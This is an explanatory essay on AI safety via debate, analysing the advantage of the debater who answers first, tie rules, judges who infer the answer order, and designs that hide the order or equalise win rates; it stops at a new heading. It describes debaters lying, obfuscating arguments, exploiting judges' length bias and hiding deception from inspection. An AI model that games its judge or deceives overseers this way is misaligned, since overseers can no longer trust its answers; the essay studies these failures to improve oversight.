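# Who answers first in AI debate: the advantage it gives, and attempts to make the game equal

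## The debate game and what counts as winning

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue in front of a judge, who is a human or a weaker AI model. The judge picks the winner, which receives the reward used in training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* while working at OpenAI, and most later work starts from their rules.

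Some tasks are harder than others for a person to supervise. For the easiest, the person can show the system what to do, as when people label photographs and the system imitates them. For others, the person cannot perform the task but can recognize success, as with a robot doing a backflip. The hardest case is an answer whose flaws are too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaws, but its criticism might also be wrong, and so might a criticism of that criticism. In debate, the two sides keep attacking each other's arguments until the dispute is narrow enough for the judge to settle.

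OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter public announcement with the same title as the paper, compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses. The jurors could not have done the experts' analysis, but they may still be able to tell which expert has the better argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the more current example of an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project. Readers of the finished study may not know that the agent computed hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and wrote about the most surprising one. A second system that gains from finding such a fault has an incentive to report it.

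### The rules

In its simplest form the 2018 game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

The judge also needs an instruction, and Irving and colleagues suggest one: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

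"AI safety via debate" uses the question of where to go on holiday as its running example. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead at first. Alice replies that Bali is ruled out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. It follows only one line of argument through a very large tree of possible ones, so much goes unmentioned, such as the beaches and the Alaskan summer. Debaters also have to stand by their answers. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was enough to defeat her original answer.

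In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a formal treatment of debate games, writes this as u₂ = −u₁, where u₁ and u₂ are the two players' payoffs. The incentives are the same if the payoffs always add up to some other fixed total. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a form of debate, sampling the judge eight times per debate. If six of the eight verdicts went to one debater, Alice, she received 0.75 and her opponent, Bob, received 0.25. Leaving aside penalties for length and format, the two rewards always added up to one.

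Debate sets the two debaters against each other so that Bob gains by exposing Alice's errors. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty instead, but rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty to apply in advance. Two debaters with a shared reward could collude on statements that sound consistent but are all false.

A debater's expected win rate is its probability of winning, averaged over questions, chance and the judge's errors. If it wins 60 of 100 debates on a fair sample of questions, the natural estimate is 60 percent. A debater that wins by confusing the judge still gets the full reward for winning.

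Irving and colleagues point out that once training is over, a user can stop the game after step 2 and take the answer, skipping the arguments in step 3. The arguments exist to let training reward some answers over others, so any change to the rules of debate has to be judged by which answers debaters learn to give.

### Why honest answers might win

The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A debater lies, in the sense used here, when it defends an answer or claim that it has reason to think is not the best or not true. For example, a debater that has worked out that Bali is the better destination but argues for Alaska is lying, even if everything it says about Alaska is accurate. It is not lying if it argues for Alaska because it mistakenly thinks Alaska is better.

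If the claim holds, the hope is that at every Nash equilibrium of the debate game, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who each pick at random with equal chances are at an equilibrium, since no other way of picking wins more often against a random opponent.

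A small calculation connects the claim to the hope. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one better than the other, and a debater with the best answer beats a debater with the worse one 70 percent of the time. Suppose too that debaters who give the same answer each win half the time. Alice's expected win rate is then:

| | Bob gives the best answer | Bob gives the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
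| Alice gives the best answer | 50% | 70% |
| Alice gives the worse answer | 30% | 50% |

Alice gains 20 percentage points by giving the best answer, whatever Bob does, and the same is true for Bob. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to give the best answer. If the 70 percent figure were 40 percent, as for a judge who is easily misled, each debater would do better with the worse answer whatever the other did, and the only equilibrium would be for both to give it. The equilibrium therefore depends on whether this figure is above 50 percent.

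There are theoretical reasons to think debate can help a judge settle questions the judge could not answer alone. For example, a judge might be able to add and to test whether a single number is prime, but not to run the million tests needed to count the primes below a million. Alice states a total and a count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to the total, so if the total is false, at least one of them is false too, and Bob names it. Alice then splits that half in two, and Bob again names a false part. After about twenty rounds they are arguing about one number, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues generalise this with a theorem from complexity theory. Given perfect play, a judge limited to quick computations can decide every problem in the class PSPACE, meaning all problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long they take. They call this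 an analogy, since the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no errors.

The assumption about computing power matters because Bob could name the false half only by counting the primes in it. A real debater may be fairly sure that a long argument is wrong and still be unable to find the faulty step. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, in which one debater can easily build a dishonest argument that its opponent cannot easily refute. Li and colleagues prove that a suitable protocol avoids the problem for claims that break down into sub-claims in a way that is not too sensitive to small errors. For those claims, honesty is a dominant strategy, which is stronger than a Nash equilibrium because it is the best policy whatever the opponent does. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a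 black box to query. The central claim is therefore proven for a restricted class of arguments but is still a conjecture for arguments in general.

The experimental evidence is also divided. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models debate questions about short stories that the judge could not read. The same model was more persuasive when it defended the correct answer, and this advantage grew as the models became more persuasive overall. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time with debate, and 60 percent when they saw only the question and the possible answers. However, the set-up favored the correct answer because debaters could show the judge verified quotations from the story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested tasks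 with no hidden text, such as mathematics and logic, and found that on these a weaker judge did little or no better with debate than when answering alone.

All of these experiments score a debater against an answer key, which is not quite a test of lying. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out that a model which sincerely believes the wrong answer might defend it as well as its opponent defends the right one. They took 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and first recorded which side each of four models consistently favoured when the questions were repeated and reworded. The models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they already favoured, which gives some support to the central claim. But when another model compared the arguments in pairs, it rated those that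 went against a model's own view as better.

Even if honest play is the equilibrium, training has to reach it. The intended method is self-play, in which copies of one model play against each other and the model learns from the results. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go and chess this way. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues used self-play for debate by having a single model both write solutions to mathematics problems and criticise them. Self-play keeps the two sides about equally strong, which debate needs because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. But self-play is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters become honest, get worse at spotting lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to the first copy that starts lying again.

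Training also teaches debaters to do whatever the judge rewards. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues saw the critic write longer and longer criticisms until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. With a limit of up to 150 words, the game stayed balanced, and debate produced more accurate solutions than training against the same judge without a critic. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) surveys such training experiments and lists exploitation of judges as an open problem. The 70 percent in the table therefore depends partly on the judge, and training will tend to change it.

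### Choosing an answer or receiving one

Under the 2018 rules, debate is free-answer, meaning each debater chooses the answer it will defend. In an assigned-side debate, the rules set which answer each debater defends, as in a school debating competition where a coin toss decides who speaks for the motion.

Most experiments have used assigned sides, including the one in the 2018 paper. Its debaters argued over the content of an image, and the researchers chose the liar in advance to test whether honesty wins. If an honest player can beat any liar, honesty is the better strategy, and a debater free to choose should learn it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues call the two arrangements "assigned-role" and "open-role". Their open-role debate is only partly open, since one debater argues for the answer it would pick itself and its opponent has to argue for the other.

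Assigned sides make win rates harder to interpret, because some answers are easier to defend than others. Khan and colleagues therefore ran each match twice, with the sides swapped, and averaged the results. If a debater wins 70 percent of its debates with one set of answers and 40 percent with the other, its 55 percent average measures its skill, and the 30-point gap reflects the sides it had to defend. In self-play, the overall win rate can't measure skill, because a model that debates its own copy wins one debate for every debate it loses and so always averages 50 percent. Only the win rate by role, such as the rate for whoever answers first, can show that the game favours one role over another.

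Irving and colleagues saw debaters' freedom to choose what to argue as one of the main reasons for optimism about debate. Lawyers must argue for their clients, and competitive debaters for their assigned side, but in this game both players may argue for the same thing. Under the heading "No one is forced to lie", they give two reasons for not having a player whose job is to fool the human: nobody knows in advance what fooling the human would consist of, and such a game would explicitly train a system to deceive. Debaters also need not claim to know the answer. For example, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank confidently, and the judge should reward her if she can defend that position against Bob's attempts to show that one is better.

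I find nothing wrong with this argument as far as it goes, but it is an argument about what the rules permit.

The argument shows that an honest option is always open to both debaters, but whether that option wins depends on the judge, as the table shows. The argument also depends heavily on step 2 allowing the two answers to be the same. When both debaters give the best answer, they are in the top left cell of the table, where neither has to defend a worse answer and each has an even chance of winning. If the designers required the answers to differ, the two cells in which the debaters agree would disappear, and in each of the remaining two, one debater would have to defend the worse answer.

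## Why choosing the answer first is an advantage

If a debate requires two different answers and both debaters choose at the same moment, both may name the best answer and break the rule. The simplest remedy is to let them choose in turn. Alice, the first debater, names an answer, and Bob, the second debater, sees it and must name a different one. If Alice knows which answer is best, she will take it, and Bob will have to defend a worse one. The answer-first advantage is the higher win rate that Alice gets from choosing first.

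Turn-order advantage is a separate effect. Once both debaters have their answers, it can favor either the earlier or the later speaker. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* derives an advantage for whoever argues last in a simple model, while *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) reports simulated debates in which the agent that spoke first won more often than chance.

### The holiday example in two moves

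The debaters already answer in turn in the 2018 paper's holiday question. In the shortest version, Alice names a destination, Bob names another, and the judge picks between them without hearing any arguments. Suppose the judge can rank any two destinations correctly. If Alice names Alaska, Bob can win by naming any better destination, such as Bali. Irving and colleagues conclude that Alice can win only by naming the best destination.

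There may be thousands of destinations. The judge compares just two, but Alice has to consider them all because Bob could name any of them. Irving and colleagues write a game of this length as ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that for question q there is an answer x that makes the judge H rule for Alice whatever reply y Bob gives.

Answering first is an advantage for Alice if she reliably finds the best destination, even though one oversight is enough to lose. Every other destination is then worse, so a judge who ranks pairs correctly will rule against Bob whenever he names a different one. Bob can avoid losing only by repeating her answer, which the 2018 rules allow. For Alice to win by naming the best destination, the game therefore needs a further rule that either forbids Bob to copy her or makes copying useless to him.

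### A tie rule in favour of the first debater

Abram Demski (2020), in *How should AI debate be judged?*, a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, described a rule under which the judge decides close calls in favour of the first debater. When Vanessa Kosoy asked why the judge could not toss a coin if the two answers were the same, Demski replied that identical answers provide no training signal, so the search for better answers could stall early. The rule is meant to encourage the debaters to give different answers. If the first debater has already given the best answer, the second then does best with a plausible lie.

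Under this tie rule, Bob may repeat Alaska, but he is certain to lose if he does, so even a 10 percent chance of winning with Bali is better. The lie has to be plausible because Bob's win rate depends on how convincing the judge finds his answer compared with Alaska.

It is unclear how many people ever meant debate to work this way. Demski presented the tie rule as how Demski had once understood debate, and recalled that descriptions of successful training usually had the first player giving the real answer and the second having to lie. Kosoy found this strange, having pictured yes/no questions with one debater on each side. But Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, also assumed that the second debater must defend the "second-most probable option". Demski's and Hubinger's accounts may not be independent, since Hubinger thanks Demski for comments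 on the paper.

### How large the advantage is

Separating the choice of answers from the argument that follows makes the advantage easier to calculate. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* separates them using a standard result about zero-sum games. Once the question and both answers are fixed, the rest of the debate is a zero-sum game in which each player sees every move. Such a game has a definite value, which is the expected payoff when both players argue as well as possible. A debater who knows this value can choose an answer without planning the whole argument.

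Write p(a, b) for the chance that answer a beats answer b when both debaters argue well. One of them always wins, so p(b, a) = 1 − p(a, b), provided that a random draw decides who speaks first in the argument. After Alice names a, Bob looks for the reply that leaves her with the lowest chance. Alice chooses with this in mind, so if Bob must give a different answer, she can secure a win rate of

max over a of [ min over b ≠ a of p(a, b) ].

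As an illustration, suppose a question has three possible answers. A beats B 80 percent of the time, A beats C 90 percent, and B beats C 70 percent. Alice's win rates are:

| | Bob answers A | Bob answers B | Bob answers C | Alice's lowest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice answers A | – | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Alice answers B | 20% | – | 70% | 20% |
| Alice answers C | 10% | 30% | – | 10% |

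Alice picks A first, Bob then picks B, and Alice wins 80 percent of the time. If the two are copies of one model, and so equally skilled, the 60-point gap between their win rates comes entirely from the order in which they chose.

Bob wants the answer that does best against A, which may not be the second-best answer. If A beat C only 75 percent of the time, Bob would choose C, even though B usually beats C. C could do better than B against A if the flaw in C takes longer to explain than the flaw in B.

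The advantage shrinks when the two best answers are nearly equal. If A beat B only 52 percent of the time, Bob would give up very little by taking B, and Alice would be two points above an even chance. Many holiday questions are probably like this. By contrast, a question about the number of primes below a million has only one correct answer, and with a good judge any other answer should nearly always lose to it. A win rate measured by role averages over both kinds of question, so it may not match the rate for either. If the first debater wins 80 percent of the time on half the questions and 52 percent on the other half, the measured rate is 66 percent.

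Demski's tie rule changes this result because it applies to all close calls, not just identical answers. Suppose the judge finds 30 percent of the debates between two nearly equal answers too close to call. Alice wins all of those and 52 percent of the rest, or about 66 percent overall (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.52). With a plain ban on copying, she would have won 52 percent. Most of her advantage would then come from the tie rule and have little to do with the quality of her answer.

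All of these figures depend on Alice being able to find the best answer. Suppose that in the three-answer example she finds A in a fraction q of her games and names B in the rest, while Bob always notices A when she misses it. She then wins 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) of her games, which is above 50 percent only if q is above one half. In self-play Bob would often miss the same answers as Alice, so her misses would lower her win rate less. The advantage of answering first should still grow as the debaters improve, and Demski also expected the first player to be winning a lot by the end of training.

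### If the second debater may copy

Suppose the three answers and their win rates stay the same, but Bob may repeat Alice's answer and a coin decides ties. Bob's best reply to A is then A, which gives him a 50 percent chance of winning instead of the 20 percent he would get with B. Alice still opens with A, because if she chose anything else, Bob would take A and usually beat her. Both debaters give the best answer and each wins half the time, so choosing first is no longer an advantage. In the 2020 discussion, Vojta Kovařík, a co-author of *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, suggested letting the second debater repeat the first one's answer for a draw. He thought this might have better equilibria but give a worse training signal.

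Under these rules, Alice, who answers first, can never guarantee herself more than 50 percent, because Bob can get half by copying her answer. Seeing the other player's move before choosing your own normally helps, or at least does no harm. Answering first is an advantage only because Alice's choice takes an answer away from Bob.

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) proves a related result for a human judge whom evidence can mislead. AI agents that know the correct answer state their answers one after another, and each sees the earlier ones. If they all agree, there is no debate, and the judge credits one of them at random. If they disagree, each presents evidence for its own answer over a number of rounds. The judge updates on the evidence as if the agents had not selected it. The correct answer may be easier or harder to support than the wrong one.

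With two agents and two possible answers, both agents give whichever answer is easier to support, true or false, even if they would slightly prefer the human to believe the other one. The proof requires these preferences to be weak and the debate to be long enough to outweigh the human's initial beliefs. It also requires an even number of agents. With an odd number, the answer with more supporters wins, so the agents' slight preference decides what they all say, regardless of which answer is easier to support. Letting debaters copy each other's answers therefore removes the advantage of answering first when there are two of them, but it doesn't make their shared answer true.

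When Bob copies Alice's answer, the designers can also set her chance of winning the tie somewhere between a coin toss and certainty. To get two different answers, they have to make copying worse for Bob than defending the best alternative. In the three-answer example, Bob can win 20 percent of the time with B, so he will copy unless Alice wins at least 80 percent of ties. If she won 60 percent of ties, Bob would still copy, and he would win 40 percent of the time. Alice would keep a small advantage, but both debaters would be giving the best answer.

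The designers must also decide what counts as a copy. If Bob answers "Alaska in July" and the judge accepts this as a different answer, Bob has a roughly even chance of winning and Alice loses most of her advantage. Demski says one difficulty in comparing answers is deciding whether two claims are different.

### If the answers beat one another in a circle

A ban on copying does not always help the first debater. Suppose three answers work like rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80 percent of the time. Whichever answer Alice names first, Bob names the one that beats it, so the formula gives Alice a 20 percent chance of winning. Letting Bob copy her answer would make no difference, because he already has a better reply.

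If Bob can't copy the first debater's answer, she can secure more than 50 percent exactly when one answer beats every other answer. If there is such an answer, she names it. Otherwise, Bob can respond to any answer she names with a different one that does at least as well. The two answers to a yes/no question can't form a circle in which each answer beats the next, so the first debater has an advantage unless the two sides are evenly matched.

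AI judges do sometimes give circular verdicts. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had a judge model compare three models' responses to the same instructions in pairs. GPT-4-Turbo gave inconsistent rankings, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, on about 4 to 8 percent of the instructions. The rate was highest when the three models were about equally good. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo gave inconsistent rankings on 21 to 23 percent. Both judges are now old models. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found less inconsistency in a stronger judge than in a weaker one, and it cites evidence that human preferences can be circular too.

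These rates probably overstate how often the second debater would benefit. Xu and colleagues count a circle even if one of the preferences is only 51 to 49, far weaker than 80 percent all round. They also trace part of the inconsistency to position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. And a circle among three answers doesn't hurt Alice if a fourth beats them all, because she can choose that one. However, none of these judges heard a debate, and arguments could create circles as well as remove them.

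### Reading off the first debater's answer

If the rules require the debaters to give different answers, a user who skips the arguments needs to know which answer to take. Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI safety, gave a reason to take the first debater's. The first debater can defend any position, so with enough training it will choose the one most likely to win. If honest and helpful answers are the most likely to win, the first debater will give them, and the user can ignore the second debater. The inequality between the roles is then useful, because the user can identify the answer the model chooses when it can defend any position.

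Hubinger acknowledges that some positions may be harder to defend for reasons unrelated to their truth, for example because the argument for them is more complicated. Suppose a simple false answer beats a complicated true one 60 percent of the time, and both beat every other answer. The first debater then chooses the false answer and the second has to defend the true one, so a user who accepts the first debater's answer gets the wrong one.

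If the answers beat one another in a circle, the first debater's choice is also much less informative. Suppose A beats B 90 percent of the time, B beats C 60 percent, and C beats A 70 percent. The formula selects C because its lowest win rate is 40 percent, compared with 30 percent for A and 10 percent for B. The user would receive an answer that usually loses to B.

Hubinger also saw a problem with the second debater's role. The proposal gives debaters tools to inspect each other's internal workings, and lets them win by showing the judge evidence of deception. But a second debater who has to defend the second-best answer must make arguments it does not believe, so the rules require some deception. Hubinger thought it unclear what test could permit this deception and still rule out a model that is deceiving its trainers.

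## What the judge infers from the order, and hiding the order

If the first debater takes the best answer, the second debater deserves to lose. Demski argued in 2020 that this causes trouble once the judge knows it. The argument is about an honest judge, meaning one who hears both sides and then rules for whichever answer seems more likely to be true. It has four steps:

1. When both debaters play well, the first debater's answer is almost always the better one.
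2. An honest judge knows this and takes it into account.
3. The judge therefore expects the second debater's criticisms to be lies and gives them little weight.
4. The first debater then loses nothing by making false claims, or by leaving its claims unsupported.

As training succeeds and the first debater gives the best answer more reliably, the judge would listen less to objections, which would weaken the incentive that made the first debater honest. Demski concluded that perfect honesty is not a stable result of training with such a judge.

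### A debate about adding numbers

Demski illustrated this with an imaginary debate about the sum of a long list of numbers, before a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. Debate should handle this by repeatedly halving the list, as with the count of primes.

In the imaginary debate, a debater loses if the judge can verify that it has said something false. If the judge catches neither debater this way, it rules honestly. The first debater gives the sum as 92 and offers no support. The second gives 91, made up of 50 for the first half and 41 for the second. The first debater calls this a lie but won't say which half is wrong. It says the judge already trusts it more, because it answered first and could pick the true answer, so saying more would only give its opponent something to attack. The judge can check that 50 and 41 make 91 but can't check either half, so the first debater wins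 because the judge trusts it more.

Distrusting both debaters doesn't help, because the judge then has many claims it can't rely on and a few sums of two numbers. Demski acknowledged that a moderately trusting judge might work but wanted to see an argument for it.

### How much the order could matter

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the judge believes that the first debater, Alice, has the better answer in 95 debates out of 100, which is odds of 19 to 1. Bob then makes a criticism that the judge thinks is five times as likely to come up if Alice's answer is the worse one (a likelihood ratio of five). By Bayes' rule, the odds on Alice fall to 19 to 5, a probability of about 79 percent, so she still wins.

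The same criticism has very different effects depending on where the judge starts:

| Judge's belief in Alice's answer before the criticism | After the criticism | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | Bob |
| 80% | 44% | Bob |
| 95% | 79% | Alice |
| 99% | 95% | Alice |

A flaw of this size changes the verdict only if the judge's starting odds that Alice is right are below 5 to 1, or about 83 percent. Once she is right more often than that and the judge knows it, the flaw no longer makes her lose the debate.

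The likelihood ratio depends on whether the judge can check the criticism. If Bob points out that Alice's two halves add up to 93, not 92, the judge can see the mistake even with a large prior in her favour. But as Demski notes, the mistake may have no bearing on her answer. If the judge can't check the criticism, the ratio may be well below five, because a skilled Bob who has to lie in most debates will learn to make good answers look bad.

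The last step of the argument also depends on how the judge's opinion becomes a reward. If the judge only names a winner, Alice's reward stays the same when the judge's confidence in her drops from 95 to 79 percent. In the 2020 discussion, Vanessa Kosoy suggested that the judge could instead state a probability for each answer, and each debater would receive its own probability minus its opponent's. If the two probabilities add up to one, Bob's criticism lowers Alice's reward from 0.90 to 0.58. This drop of 0.32 is smaller than the 0.67 drop the same criticism would cause if the judge had started at even odds.

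A judge who discounts Bob's criticisms also gives him less reason to find good ones. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a win is evidence for an answer only if the opponent is raising all the relevant criticisms. If Bob has stopped looking for them, a user learns little from Alice's wins.

### Replies that change how the judge decides

Paul Christiano, one of the people who introduced debate, replied in the 2020 discussion with a rule under which the judge relies much less on overall trust. If no time remains, the judge makes a best guess. If time remains and neither debater has challenged the other, the judge assumes that each could have defended all its statements in a slightly shorter debate. If a debater challenges a statement, the rest of the debate is about that statement, and the judge decides the winner on it alone. The OpenAI rules of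 late 2019 worked this way. Christiano said that newer rules would return to the original question afterwards and penalize whoever had made the untenable claim.

Under this rule, Alice, the first debater in the adding example, can't win by keeping quiet. If she challenges neither 50 nor 41, the judge treats both as defensible and Bob wins. If she challenges 50, they keep halving the list until the judge can add the remaining numbers directly, and then it doesn't matter who answered first.

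Christiano disputes that a judge who knows the order should therefore discount the criticism. I think he is right when the dispute can reach something the judge can check. When it can't, the judge has to guess, and an honest best guess would still take the order into account. Christiano called it an open question how much a judge can infer from knowing that a statement would survive a debate of a given length. He also accepted that his assumption about unchallenged statements is false at the start of training.

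Demski also objected that debaters who know when the debate will end can save unsupported claims for the last turn, when nobody can answer them. Christiano replied that a judge with no time left should accept only what is self-evident. A debater who says "I don't know but I suspect X" should then beat one who asserts X. This makes bluffing less attractive, provided the judge ignores which debater is speaking.

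In *Writeup*, their account of the OpenAI experiments of late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a second instruction, which is for the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. A debater loses if there is compelling evidence that they lied, and the judge can accept any claim that both debaters agree on. Looking for a lie may be much easier than weighing one whole case against another.

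Under this reply, the judge rules against Alice if Bob proves that she lied, even if her answer is still 79 percent likely to be the better one. A debater with the right answer can therefore lose because of a lie on a side issue. The instruction also does not hide the order. A judge who assumes that one debater is honest, and knows that Alice answered first, will guess that she is the honest one and may demand more proof before deciding that she lied. The OpenAI judges had no such clue, because the debater defending the correct answer and the one defending a worse answer wrote at the same time.

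Both debaters may be lying. Barnes and colleagues argue that honesty is still the best strategy if an honest debater beats every dishonest one more than half the time, however the judge would rule between two liars. But they worry about training, where both debaters may start out dishonest, because a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives them no credit for lying a little less.

In a partial answer, a reader commented below the write-up that the debater who lies more often will tend to be caught first. Suppose Alice tells a lie that Bob can expose in 10 percent of rounds, and Bob tells one that she can expose in 20 percent. Bob loses about 69 percent of the rounds in which only one of them is caught, so lying less does help. The commenter added that this depends on how strict judges are about irrelevant points, since a debater in trouble will argue that the point doesn't matter.

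The rules could also let the judge decline to choose. Anthropic (2023) describes a protocol in which a debate can go undecided if neither side presents a complete and convincing argument. A talk on the same kind of debate, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, describes a judge who thinks one debater argued much better and still reports 50-50. In the adding example, Alice would then get at most a draw for the unsupported 92.

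This removes her win by default, but it also gives Bob a reason to create confusion, because a draw is better than the loss he would otherwise expect. Barnes and colleagues list forced draws among their concerns. Anthropic also trains the judge on questions with known answers. If the judge could see who answered first, this training might make the problem worse, because relying on the order would make its verdicts more accurate.

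### Is the order really to blame?

In the 2020 discussion, Kosoy defended the honest judge by arguing that poor feedback early in training would matter less if the debaters learned from more than their own wins and losses, for example from debates between humans. This answers Demski's worry that an honest judge can't teach beginners much, but not the worry about a judge who trusts the first debater too much at the end.

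Kosoy also pointed out that, even when the debate treats both sides alike, a judge may get used to giving high scores and stop examining the arguments if the answers are nearly always good. Kosoy thought yes/no debates avoid this because the judge can't know in advance which side is right.

This point casts doubt on whether removing the order is enough, but it does not refute Demski's argument. Trusting both debaters equally is less harmful than trusting the first one more. If the judge gives two conflicting answers the same high score, a good criticism can still lead the judge to favor one. But the judge may stop reading the criticism carefully. In the Bayesian illustration, this complacency lowers the likelihood ratio, while knowing the order raises the starting odds.

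### Hiding the order from the judge

Demski proposed that the debaters still choose their answers one after the other, but that the judge not be told who went first. The judge would see both answers without any sign of the order. For example, a coin toss could decide which appears on the left.

Hiding the order leaves the answer-first advantage in place, because Alice still gets the best answer if she can find it. But she now has to win with her arguments. The judge starts at even odds, so the criticism that left her at 79 percent would leave her at 17 percent. The designers still know who answered first, so a user can take the first debater's answer after training. Demski said hiding the order "mostly solves my problem".

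Even if the order is hidden from the judge, the debaters may be able to reveal it. Alice could argue that Bob's answer looks like something a debater would choose after seeing hers. If she said "Alaska" and he said "Alaska in July", the judge might well believe her. Either debater can claim to have gone first, so the judge should give the claim weight only if there is a good reason to believe it.

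Suppose Alice's argument convinces the judge that she is four times as likely to have answered first as second, and that the first answer is the better one 95 percent of the time. The judge then gives her answer a 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 77 percent, chance of being the better one. A criticism from Bob with a likelihood ratio of 5 would still reduce this to about 40 percent, and he would win. A partial leak of this size does much less damage than revealing the order with certainty.

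A more serious problem is that the debaters' internals can reveal who answered first. With inspection tools like those in Hubinger's proposal, Alice could show that Bob's network was processing her answer when he chose his own. Demski thought this would completely ruin the mechanism. The designers would have to choose between hiding the order and using a tool that might expose deception.

### Four agents and a secret coin

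Kosoy responded in the 2020 discussion with a design that uses four AI agents to separate choosing the answers from arguing about them. A1 and A2 each give an answer and take no further part. B1 and B2 then debate the two answers. B1 gains if the judge prefers A1's answer, and B2 gains if the judge prefers A2's.

Before the answers, a coin toss makes one of A1 and A2 the proponent and the other the opponent. A1 and A2 see the result, but B1, B2 and the judge do not. At the end, the judge gives a probability p₁ that A1's answer is correct and p₂ that A2's is. The rewards are:

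| Agent | If A1 is the proponent | If A2 is the proponent |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | p₁ | −p₂ |
| A2 | −p₁ | p₂ |
| B1 | p₁ − p₂ | p₁ − p₂ |
| B2 | p₂ − p₁ | p₂ − p₁ |

The answerers' rewards depend only on the probability the judge assigns to the proponent's answer. A higher probability raises the proponent's reward and lowers the opponent's. The opponent benefits from convincing the judge of its own answer only when this makes the proponent's answer seem less likely.

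For example, suppose A1 is the proponent and gives the best answer. If A2 repeats it, the judge might put both at 0.9, so A1 gets 0.9 and A2 gets −0.9. If A2 gives a plausible alternative, the judge might put A1's answer at 0.8 and A2's at 0.2. A2 then gets −0.8, and B1 and B2 get 0.6 and −0.6. The rules don't need to forbid copying, because copying already lowers the opponent's reward by 0.1. The coin toss also gives two copies of the same model different roles, which helps if they would otherwise give the same answer. Over many tosses each answerer is the proponent half the time, so two equally skilled answerers have the same expected reward.

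The design is meant to keep the debaters' internals from leaking the result of the coin flip. Kosoy assumes that B1 and B2 can inspect each other but not A1 or A2. Neither B1 nor B2 has information about how the coin landed, so neither can find proof of it in the other. Searching B2's network might reveal that B2 rates A1's answer as better, but the judge should want that evidence because it is about the answers.

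The design doesn't remove clues in the answers themselves. B1 can still argue that A2's answer looks like a decoy, since it knows that one of the two came from an opponent. Kosoy claimed only that the judge "ostensibly" remains unbiased. The design also prevents the inspection tools from examining the agents that choose the answers, whose honesty matters most to a user. Nor does it stop the lying, because when the proponent gives the best answer, the opponent does better with a worse one, which one of the arguers then has to defend.

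### Whether Demski changed position

Later in the 2020 discussion, Demski came to think the concern about order could be addressed, but only with a somewhat complex mechanism. Christiano disagreed that it was an objection to the basic strategy and did not think it very important.

In a later post, Demski still expected the second debater in an ordinary debate to lie, and still found it strange to ask a judge to assume that one debater is honest. Demski now proposed that the judge assess each statement on its merits as the debate goes along. A debater gains one point for a successful objection and loses two when its own statement is successfully attacked. Either debater may concede instead of continuing.

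Conceding would weaken the case for discounting Bob's criticism. If he concedes whenever Alice is right, an objection from him is a sign that something is wrong, and the judge should take it seriously. But Rohin Shah, who also took part in the 2020 discussion, pointed out that Bob might concede even when Alice is lying. If she has a probability p of defeating his objection, making it earns him 1 − 2p points on average, so he does better to say nothing when p is above 50 percent. Demski agreed that this was a bad result, and eventually acknowledged that the benefit claimed for the new scoring depended on odd assumptions.

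The exchange did change Demski's mind about debaters who answer at the same time. Demski had assumed that they would vary their answers at random to avoid a draw, since neither can win if both say the same thing. Shah replied that if a worse answer loses, both debaters would rather give the best answer and draw. Demski accepted this, but still doubted that a worse answer would always lose, because its defender could keep attacking and hope to have the last word.

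## Game designs that give both debaters the same expected win rate

If the judge doesn't know who answered first, it can't favour the first debater for that reason. But the first debater still has the better answer and should win more often. Other designs try to make the win rates equal. Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that going first could be a significant advantage or disadvantage. They thought designers could measure the effect, and suggested simultaneous moves, two debates with the roles swapped, or a handicap as remedies.

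### Four meanings of symmetry

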